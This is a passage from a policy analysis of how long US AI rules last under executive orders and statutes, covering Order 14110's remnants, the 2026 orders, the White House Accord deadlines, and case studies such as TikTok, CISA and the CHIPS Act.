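| Order 14179 | Trump, January 2025 | Review of work done under Order 14110 | Led to an AI action plan in July 2025 |
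| Order 14409 | Trump, June 2026 | Cyber defense and voluntary access to frontier models | In force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Trump, June 2026 | Military and intelligence use | In force |

Biden had little reason to revoke the first two orders, because neither put any duty on companies and Democrats agreed with most of the content. Order 13859 asked agencies to prioritize AI research, share data with researchers and help write standards. Order 13960 set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and had each agency publish a yearly list of its AI systems.

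Congress also wrote large parts of both orders into law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act included much of what was in Order 13859, and a section of the FY2023 NDAA made the yearly lists of AI uses a statutory duty. After that, revoking the orders would have achieved very little. Agencies were still slow to comply, and in late 2022 about half had apparently not published a list. By 2024, agencies were reporting more than 1,700 uses of AI.

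### What is left of Order 14110

Order 14110 assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, which had finished many of them by the time Trump took office. Revoking the order did not by itself undo that work, so three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

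| Work under Order 14110 | Position in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large models | Permanent rule still in draft | Ended |
| Frontier model testing by the AI Safety Institute | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued under a new name |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Issued in March 2024 | Replaced, with much of its structure kept |
| Risk guidance for generative AI | Published in July 2024 | Stayed available for voluntary use |
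| National security memorandum | Signed in October 2024 | Stayed in place until June 2026 |

**The reporting duty** ended. It had required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

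The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Critics thought Congress had meant this power for surveys of military suppliers, not for continuing oversight of software companies, but no court ruled on the question. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. A final rule would have slowed Trump down only a little, because rules under that act are exempt from much of the usual procedure.

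The threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use, although the federal reporting duty has ended. California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model, so developers of models above it still have reporting duties, but to the state.

**The AI Safety Institute** survived because it didn't depend on the order. Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for testing AI, and the Commerce Department set up the institute within days to do that work, using powers the agency already had. The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. It still tests frontier models, and Congress later funded it.

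But its influence may have shrunk. Under Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department only has to be consulted, and the May draft didn't require even that, according to BGR.

**The guidance to agencies** mostly continued. The Biden budget office's March 2024 memo required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration's April 2025 replacement kept the officers and most of the testing, but merged the safety and rights categories into one called "high-impact AI" and dropped much of the emphasis on fairness. In June 2026, Trump told officials writing rules for national security systems to stay as consistent with the 2025 memo as they could. He has therefore extended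 some of the structure of Biden's order, which he had revoked, to national security systems.

Of these three, only the one that imposed a duty on private companies disappeared completely. The parts that survived were either voluntary for companies or concerned the government's own conduct. This may be because the Trump administration objected most to burdens on industry, but the draft rule was also the least finished of the three.

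### The chip export rule of January 2025

Agency rules don't always outlast a change of president. In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips to almost the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought the chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off. The rule also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed models.

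Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Nvidia attacked it, and several governments complained about being placed in the capped group. On May 13, the department announced that it would repeal the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

The department could move this fast because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to take public comments first. The Biden administration had used the same exemption to issue the rule. The timing also made the rule easy to undo, since no company had yet reorganized its business around it. The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed in force, as did earlier controls on chip sales to China.

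### The orders and memoranda of 2026

The president who issued Order 14409 had repeatedly criticized AI regulation, but the order brought back part of what the Trump administration had removed. Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, and can give it access to the model for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners. This is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required written reports, but access to the model itself could reveal more than those reports did.

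The order also rules out using that section to create a mandatory license for AI models. This limits how officials can read the order, but Congress could still require one. Given the steel case, a president probably couldn't have created a general licensing system alone anyway.

In early August, the administration presented the voluntary framework to leading AI companies at the White House but didn't publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, and on September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). It may make sense to keep the cyber tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train to pass them and might help attackers. But because the framework is secret too, outsiders can't tell what the companies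 agreed to or whether they are doing it.

Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's Memorandum 25. Biden's memorandum had lasted 589 days, most of them under Trump. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) treats the June order and memorandum as a pair. In them, the president uses different kinds of power over the same companies.

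In the memorandum, Trump uses the government's position as a customer of AI companies. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts where the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year. The military was already a large customer. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

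This can put pressure on a company without any new statute. But a president can also use it against a developer's own safety restrictions. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been in a dispute over contract terms in February. A clause that stops a company from switching off a system could also stop it from withdrawing one it considers unsafe. A later president could change the policy with another memorandum.

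### The White House Accord as a test of promises

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House now lists xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead.) The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside audits and review by an independent board committee.

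Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI didn't include the Federal Trade Commission, which could in principle pursue a company for a misleading public promise.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials met the companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

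| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

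Most of these steps should be easy to check and fairly easy to complete. The larger AI developers already have safety teams, and they can hire an auditor by signing a contract. If all six companies meet the December deadline, that will mostly confirm what we already knew, that they are willing to be seen cooperating. We would learn more from a missed deadline. The last item is the weakest because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting, in the White House's wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

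The audit itself is the harder part, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates also leave open who counts as independent, what an auditor gets to see, and whether the public will see the results. An auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones. The argument is sound, even though auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to prefer one that won't find much.

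*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the earlier round of promises, made in 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent. Companies probably lost points for good security work that they don't describe in public, but the range of scores is still wide enough to suggest that companies can act very differently after making the same promise.

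The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation but noted that questions remain (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

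The White House was considering whether to give the accord's commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He could make audits a condition of some federal contracts, but the administration would almost certainly need an act of Congress to require them of every frontier developer, including those that never signed the accord.

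### The case for using orders anyway

An order can put people to work on a problem while Congress is still debating it. The AI Safety Institute opened within days of Order 14110 and was testing models in 2024, the year Congress failed to pass a bill authorizing it. Trump also set a shorter deadline than Congress did for work on military AI. The FY2026 NDAA gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish its framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to review how they buy such models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found it unclear how the Pentagon would coordinate the two efforts. Short deadlines can also lead to rushed work, and officials can miss them.

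Orders are also easier to correct than statutes. Nobody knew in 2023 whether 10^26 operations was a sensible threshold, and Biden's order let the commerce secretary change it. If Congress had written the same number into a statute without letting the secretary change it, fixing a mistake could have taken years.

The strongest argument for orders is that Congress sometimes turns them into law. In August 2023, Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, using the same 1977 emergency law that later failed to support Trump's tariffs. The Treasury Department's detailed rule took effect in January 2025, and the Trump administration kept it. That December, Congress put a version of the limits into the FY2026 NDAA. When Congress voted, officials had already shown that such limits could work, and investors had begun to adapt.

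*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to suggest why this can happen. A group that is too weak to get a bill through Congress may get an order from a sympathetic president. If the order strengthens the group or softens its opponents, later politicians may find the policy harder to reverse. AI auditors could become such a group if the accord gives them steady business. But the process can fail at the start, as it did with Biden's reporting duty, which didn't benefit any organized group enough to make a successor hesitate to undo it.

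Congress can also stop partway in turning an executive policy into statute. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, and Congress has required reports about it without writing the policy itself into law. The FY2024 NDAA requires a briefing within 30 days of any change, and the FY2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The FY2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. The Pentagon must therefore tell Congress about changes to the policy, but it can still make them. In June 2026, Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days.

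## Statutes: how often they are repealed and how they fail without repeal

Congress rarely repeals a major law outright. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead searched old newspapers and reference books for every major repeal between 1877 and 2012. Their article, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, reports 89, or about two every three years. By comparison, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's presidential orders and memoranda in one document.

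Those numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the 89 include only repeals of landmark laws, while some of the 78 documents were minor. But opponents of a law often don't need to repeal it. Officials can fail to carry it out, decline to enforce it or withhold its funding, and Congress can let it expire. All four have happened to federal technology laws since 2020.

### When Congress changes its mind

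LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) explains that repeals come in bursts. They are most likely when a party returns to power after a long time in the minority and its members mostly agree with one another. Ragusa and Birkhead estimate that, for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity roughly tripled the probability of a repeal (a 208 percent increase). Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

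Amendments are more common than repeals and harder to interpret, since they can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified coalitions. According to a summary of their later research in the grant database Grantome, laws also last longer when they are less complex and less divisive.

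Thrower found the opposite for executive orders, which presidents revoked more often if they were issued during one-party control. A possible explanation is that a unified majority can write a clear law and rely on the Senate's rules to protect it afterward. Executive orders have no such protection, so a bolder order may only give later presidents more reason to revoke it.

Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will need the agreement of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, unless Congress overrides a veto. Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that Congress would amend such a law fairly soon. Amendments could be good or bad for AI safety, but according to the grant summary, companies have less reason to invest in complying with a law if they think Congress will soon change it.

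Federal programs end more often than landmark laws are repealed. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. The more the party makeup of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created a program, the more likely the program was to be cut or ended. David Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created after 1946 were gone by 1997. Both results are consistent with the low number of repeals, because a program can end without a repeal when its funding runs out.

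*The roots of legislative durability*, a 2016 dissertation by Michelle Whyman, has the largest dataset, covering 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions usually had long deliberation, went to several committees, and came to a vote before the last moments of a session. Their bills also tended to leave out unrelated material. An AI safety provision added to the NDAA in December would lack at least two of these traits. However, the pattern may partly reflect which kinds of provisions end up in late, mixed bills, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which passed in such a bill, was still law almost six years later.

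### How veto points protect a law

The veto points that make a bill hard to pass also make a law hard to repeal. In the earlier example, 100 senators are numbered by their favorite policy, from strictest (1) to loosest (100). Suppose Congress has moved a policy from 90 to 50, and a new president wants to move it back. A looser bill needs 60 votes, so it needs the vote of senator 41, who already finds 50 too loose and will vote against anything looser.

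Now suppose an election shifts every senator's favorite policy 10 points toward looser rules. The deciding senator is now at 51 and would accept a bill that moves the policy to just under 52. To return the policy to 90, supporters would need that senator to be past 70, which is halfway between the current policy and 90, so the whole Senate would have to shift about 30 points. If the policy were in an executive order instead, the president could move it to 100 on the first day in office.

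The example suggests that Congress trims laws much more often than it repeals them. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, fits this pattern. Members held more than fifty votes on repealing it between 2013 and 2016. In 2017, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers and used reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, but repeal still failed in the Senate, 49–51. That December, they cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero instead.

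The protection can fail, as it did for the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which Congress passed in 1988 and repealed a year later (Econlib, *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*). The act gave older Americans new health benefits, funded by an extra tax on the better-off among them. Many of those taxed already had similar coverage and complained loudly. An AI testing requirement could be vulnerable to repeal for a similar reason, because developers would start paying for it at once, while nobody would notice the disasters it prevented.

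### Why laws and orders are hard to compare

Congress tends to enact policies that many people already accept, and presidents often turn to executive orders when Congress won't act. The difference between the reversal rates of laws and orders therefore doesn't measure how much protection a policy gains by being a statute.

Suppose the next administration has a 5 percent chance of undoing any consensus policy and a 50 percent chance of undoing any contested one, whether the policy is a law or an order.

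| | Consensus policies | Contested policies | Expected reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 laws | 18 | 2 | 1.9 | About 10% |
| 20 orders | 5 | 15 | 7.75 | About 39% |

Orders look four times as fragile as laws in this example, although the choice of instrument has no effect. In reality it surely has some effect, because revoking an order is much easier than repealing a law. But none of the studies above separates that effect from the effect of differences in what laws and orders contain. Presidents also issue many minor orders that no successor bothers to revoke, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

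A better comparison would follow one policy as both an executive order and a statute, but few policies have taken both forms. One is the separation of TikTok from its Chinese owner, which a president tried to achieve by order before Congress tried by statute.

### Duties that agencies don't carry out

The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave a few federal offices modest tasks, including writing guidance for agencies on using AI and creating a job category for AI specialists. Few people objected, and Congress has never repealed the act, but the offices did not finish most of the work on time.

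In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked 45 duties in the act and in Trump's two early AI orders. They searched public sources in October and November 2022 and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a duty was vague.

| Source of the duties | Implemented | Not implemented | Couldn't be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
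| Order 13859 (2019) | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Order 13960 (2020) | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| All 45 duties | 27% | 16% | 58% |

(The published table has two of its column headings swapped, but the paper's text makes clear which is which.)

Agencies complied least with the statute, but this is only weak evidence against the view that they take laws more seriously than orders, because the act's percentages are based on just six duties. Four of those duties had deadlines, and agencies missed all four. The failures were also linked, because agencies couldn't write plans to follow guidance that the White House budget office hadn't issued. Many duties in the orders had no deadline or clear product, so failures to carry them out were much harder to detect.

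A duty that an agency met on paper could still achieve very little. Order 13859 led to a requirement that agencies publish plans listing their powers to regulate AI. Only 5 of the 41 agencies that probably had to comply did so. One of the five, the Energy Department, wrote "None" in every section, while the health department listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI.

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier version of the study, blamed weak leadership and a lack of capacity. Later events suggest that leadership mattered a lot.

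| Duty in the act | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for an AI job category | May 2021 | Not done by November 2022 |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | October 2021 | Issued in March 2024 |
| Agencies' plans to follow the guidance | April 2022 | Published by most large agencies in fall 2024 |
| AI job category and estimate of staff needed | July 2022 | Still overdue in February 2024 |

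The guidance came out 29 months late. Biden's October 2023 order had given the budget office 150 days to issue guidance of this kind, and the office issued it on day 150. The order got the office to do what a statute had already required for years, though public interest in AI had also grown much stronger by then, which probably helped.

Agencies also carried out much of the rest of Biden's order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and hiring duties that were due by the end of March 2024. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that all 13 were fully implemented. They also found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published plans or stated that they didn't use AI, compared with the 12 percent that had published plans under the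 2019 order.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could verify only 49 of the 69 duties that were due within 180 days and that the White House said were complete. The work also had little money behind it. Wang and colleagues found that 65 percent of agencies hadn't specifically asked for AI funding in their budget requests. They also found that 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers already had another major job.

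The personnel office carried out its share of the act more slowly. It finished a list of AI skills in July 2023, about a year late, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. At a House hearing, Representative Nancy Mace complained that the office had still produced neither the job category nor the staffing estimate. Nextgov's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that the office was still behind in February. The office now has fewer people to do the work. Its staff fell by 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), and GAO warned that the cuts risk worsening the office's existing skills gaps.

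In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for meeting their AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025. GAO can't enforce its recommendations, so agencies can disagree with them or leave them open. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can investigate and embarrass an agency but can't order it to act either. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had done so unlawfully but didn't reinstate them.

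A court can order an agency to do something specific that a law requires. In 2013, for example, a judge ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had broken the law by missing deadlines for food safety rules, and the agency had to accept a new schedule. The advocacy group that sued could point to members who might get sick from unsafe food, but it's hard to think of anyone who could show a similar injury from the government's lack of a job category for AI specialists. Congress could cut the personnel office's budget as punishment, but then the office would have even fewer people to do the job.

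Agencies can sometimes avoid a duty by deciding that it doesn't apply. The budget office's 2025 memo requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, and agencies decide which uses qualify. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department had reclassified two AI tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The new label may well be right, since both tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But if a federal AI law let developers decide whether their own models were dangerous, they could avoid its requirements in the same way, and they would have much more money at stake.

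### A law the president chose not to enforce

Congress passed the 2024 law on TikTok by large majorities, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The executive branch then refused to enforce it for a year.

Members of both parties feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. Trump had tried to restrict the app by executive order in August 2020, but federal courts blocked the restrictions before they took full effect, and Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

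The House then passed a standalone TikTok bill 352–65 in March 2024, and leaders put a revised version into that April's foreign aid package. The revision gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept it available would owe penalties of up to $5,000 per American user, a theoretical maximum of around $850 billion for about 170 million users.

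The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way and that binding agreements were in place. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent. The deadline passed on January 19, and Trump took office on January 20.

| Trump's order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
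| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

In these orders, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law. He did not use the law's 90-day extension, which required a certification he never made and would have run out in April 2025 anyway.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks. They restored it after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they wouldn't be penalized. In her letters, which became public in July 2025, she also said the Justice Department was giving up its claims against the companies. Many legal scholars doubt that an attorney general can release companies from a statute like this. Since the government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, a later administration could in principle sue over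 what the companies did that year.

The sale closed on January 22, 2026, 368 days after the deadline. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new American company, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15 percent each. The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, although the law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on operating such an algorithm. Critics think the license breaks the law, but the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had approved the plan in September 2025.

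During that year, almost nobody could have forced the government to enforce the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and in 2023 it rejected two states' attempt to make the government arrest more immigrants. Members of Congress usually can't sue just because the president ignores a law they voted for. They could have held up nominees or funding, but few showed much interest. The app was popular, and many members may have been relieved to see it stay.

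Still, the statute achieved more than the 2020 order. Courts stopped the order and the next president revoked it, while the statute led to a late and incomplete change of ownership. ByteDance had reason to sell because the ban remained law and could be enforced if Trump stopped suspending it. The episode also let Trump decide every few months whether one of the country's most popular apps stayed legal in practice, and let him help choose its buyer.

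In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the Corporate Transparency Act, the ownership reporting law in the FY2021 defense bill. It used a power in the act to make exemptions. The exemption covers more than 99 percent of the businesses that would have had to report. The act now does very little, though a future Treasury could reverse the exemption with a new rule.

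### A law that ran out

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious web address, with the government or one another. Companies, both parties and the Trump administration supported the law, but it lapsed because Congress had set it to expire on September 30, 2025, and had not renewed it by then.

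The House Homeland Security Committee approved a ten-year renewal 25–0 that September. In the Senate, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Gary Peters also wanted ten years. But Rand Paul chaired the Senate committee with jurisdiction and wanted any renewal to limit the federal cybersecurity agency's involvement in online speech. Paul objected when Peters asked for unanimous consent, and the act expired on October 1, the same day government funding lapsed.

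The law that reopened the government on November 12 revived the act until January 30, 2026. Congress missed that deadline too, by a few days. A funding package signed on February 3 extended the act to September 30, 2026, so its supporters needed another bill to carry the next extension by then.

When a law has a sunset, its supporters must pass a bill to keep it, whereas opponents of a permanent law must pass one to repeal it. The act's supporters therefore needed both chambers and the president to renew it, and Paul could obstruct them as a committee chair. The Senate could have bypassed him through cloture, but that would have used floor time on a law that most senators saw as routine.

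After the act lapsed, its protections still covered information that companies had already shared, but company lawyers had to decide whether sharing new information was worth the risk. We don't know how much sharing stopped, because companies don't publish that data. The act also requires inspectors general to report on how agencies use it, but those reports can't restore the lapsed protections.

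Sunsets can still be worth accepting, because some members will vote for a new power only if it ends on a known date, and an expiry date can make Congress revisit a law that has aged badly. But AI developers would probably be glad to see a safety duty on them expire, and their allies would only have to delay the renewal. The 2015 act lapsed even though the affected companies lobbied to save it.

### Money that changed hands on new terms

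The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States. Congress appropriated that money in the act itself, so the factory grants, unlike the act's regional technology grants, didn't depend on yearly funding bills. In March 2025, President Trump called the act a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress didn't repeal it, and the administration turned to the grants instead.

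The government awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in November 2024 and had paid out about $2.2 billion by August 2025. The administration then agreed to take roughly 10 percent of the company's stock, paying with the $5.7 billion left in the grant and $3.2 billion from a related program for military chips. The deal also ended the government's right to take back some of the money already paid or to share in certain profits.

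Supporters reasonably argued that taxpayers should get something for their money. But the original grant paid Intel as it reached milestones in building factories, and owning stock gives the government much less control over whether they get built. Congress had debated a grant program but never voted on making the government one of Intel's largest shareholders.

In another case, the administration took back all the money. The Biden administration had chosen a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the national chip research center that the act requires. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to reclaim up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, arguing that Biden officials had set it up illegally. The requirement for a research center stayed in the law.

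A company that loses a federal award can often sue for breach of contract. Intel was never likely to sue, because it badly needed cash and Trump had publicly demanded its chief executive's resignation two weeks before the deal. Natcast would have had to sue the department that provided most of its money. The court that handles most such claims can award damages but usually can't restart a program.

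Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 to try to stop presidents from withholding money. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and can normally hold the money for only 45 days while Congress decides. The head of GAO can sue to have the money released, but has done so only once, in 1975. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because the groups that sued probably couldn't do so under the 1974 act. The act wouldn't have helped much with Intel, because the government did spend that money, but bought something different with it.

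The CHIPS Act's tax credit did much better. It covered 25 percent of the cost of a chip factory, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in July 2025, a few months after Trump asked for the act's repeal. A company claims the credit on its tax return without negotiating an award with the Commerce Department. If the government refused to pay, the company would have a clear legal claim in court. A president has more difficulty redirecting money distributed by formula than money an official awards by agreement.

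### Building enforcement into a law

Congress can make a statute harder to ignore, though each method has a cost.

Congress can write a rule, known as a "hammer", that takes effect automatically if an agency does nothing. A 1984 law banned companies from burying various kinds of untreated hazardous waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued treatment standards. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish on time, and the EPA met most of the deadlines.

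A hammer provision for AI might require frontier developers to publish the full results of their own safety tests until an agency had written a more precise rule. Developers who disliked that requirement would press the agency to write the rule quickly, but they would also anticipate the provision and oppose it in committee.

Congress can let people sue companies directly. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people collect $500 for many kinds of illegal call, so they can enforce it even when federal officials lose interest. It has produced a lot of lawsuits over technicalities. But Congress can't give everyone the right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for those alerts, because the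 bureau hadn't sent the others' reports to anyone.

That ruling is a serious obstacle to AI safety law. If a developer skipped a required test for biological weapons and nothing went wrong, probably nobody could show the kind of injury the Court requires. Private lawsuits would work much better for people harmed by a chatbot or a deepfake.

State attorneys general are a more promising choice to enforce a testing duty. Congress has let them enforce several federal laws, including the 1998 law on children's online privacy. They don't answer to the president, and at least some of them usually belong to the other party. If Congress preempts state AI rules with a federal one, it could still let states enforce the federal rule. Companies would then have uniform rules, and enforcement wouldn't be left to one official in Washington. Companies might still object, since part of the appeal of preemption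 is escaping attorneys general like California's.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows the risk of leaving these methods out. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the act's 48-hour removal rule. A victim can't use the act to sue a website that leaves an image up, even if the commission ignores the victim's complaint. The DEFIANCE Act wouldn't let victims enforce the removal rule either.

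## Laws that outlast the technology they govern

Supporters of an AI safety law usually want it to last, but the veto points that protect a law from repeal also make its mistakes hard to fix. A sensible rule about technology can become a mistake just because the technology changes.

### Email that Congress presumed abandoned

In 1986, most people who used email downloaded it to their own computers. Storage was expensive, so email companies had little reason to keep old messages. That year, as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, which covers how investigators can get messages from the companies that hold them. Courts had held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, generally doesn't protect information that people share with a company, and Congress wanted to fill that gap in privacy, according to the Congressional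 Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)*.

The act required a search warrant for unopened email up to 180 days old. For anything older, investigators could use a subpoena, which doesn't require them to show a judge probable cause. The theory was that anyone who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. After free webmail arrived, people began to keep their old email, so the act gave the weakest protection to messages they had deliberately saved.

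A federal appeals court fixed most of this in 2010, when it held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email much as it protects phone calls and letters. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from a supplement seller's accounts without a warrant, but the court let prosecutors use them because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production of All Stored Electronic Communications* (Lee and Marsh, 2011) contrasts the court's Fourth Amendment holding with the subpoena rule still in the statute.

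The ruling bound only four states, but large email companies began demanding warrants everywhere, and in 2013 the Justice Department adopted a policy of using warrants. A department official told Congress that year that the 180-day line had no principled basis.

Congress still didn't remove the 180-day rule. The Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for email of any age, passed the House 419–0 in April 2016. In the Senate Judiciary Committee, its sponsors withdrew it after other senators tried to add new surveillance powers for the FBI. Civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can't get warrants, also wanted an exception. The House passed the bill again in 2017 and included it in its defense bill in 2018, but the proposal never became law. PolicyRisk's *Stored Communications Act* still described the rule as current law in May 2026.

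Hardly anyone defended the rule, but it survived because a bill to fix it gave senators and agencies a chance to ask for other things. The workaround has been good enough for most email users, but it depends on one appeals court's ruling, a policy the Justice Department could change, and companies' willingness to refuse a subpoena.

An outdated AI safety law would probably have no such workaround. Judges could repair the email rule because the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but it gives nobody a right to have AI models tested. Email companies also wanted to reassure their customers, whereas few AI developers would volunteer for a stricter duty than the one in the statute.

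### The general wording of Section 230

Section 230, passed in 1996, has aged very differently. Its central 26-word sentence prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service with message boards. Google and Facebook didn't exist yet, but courts have readily applied the sentence to search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. It contains no number, and it depends on who created the material, which people can still ask about a new service.

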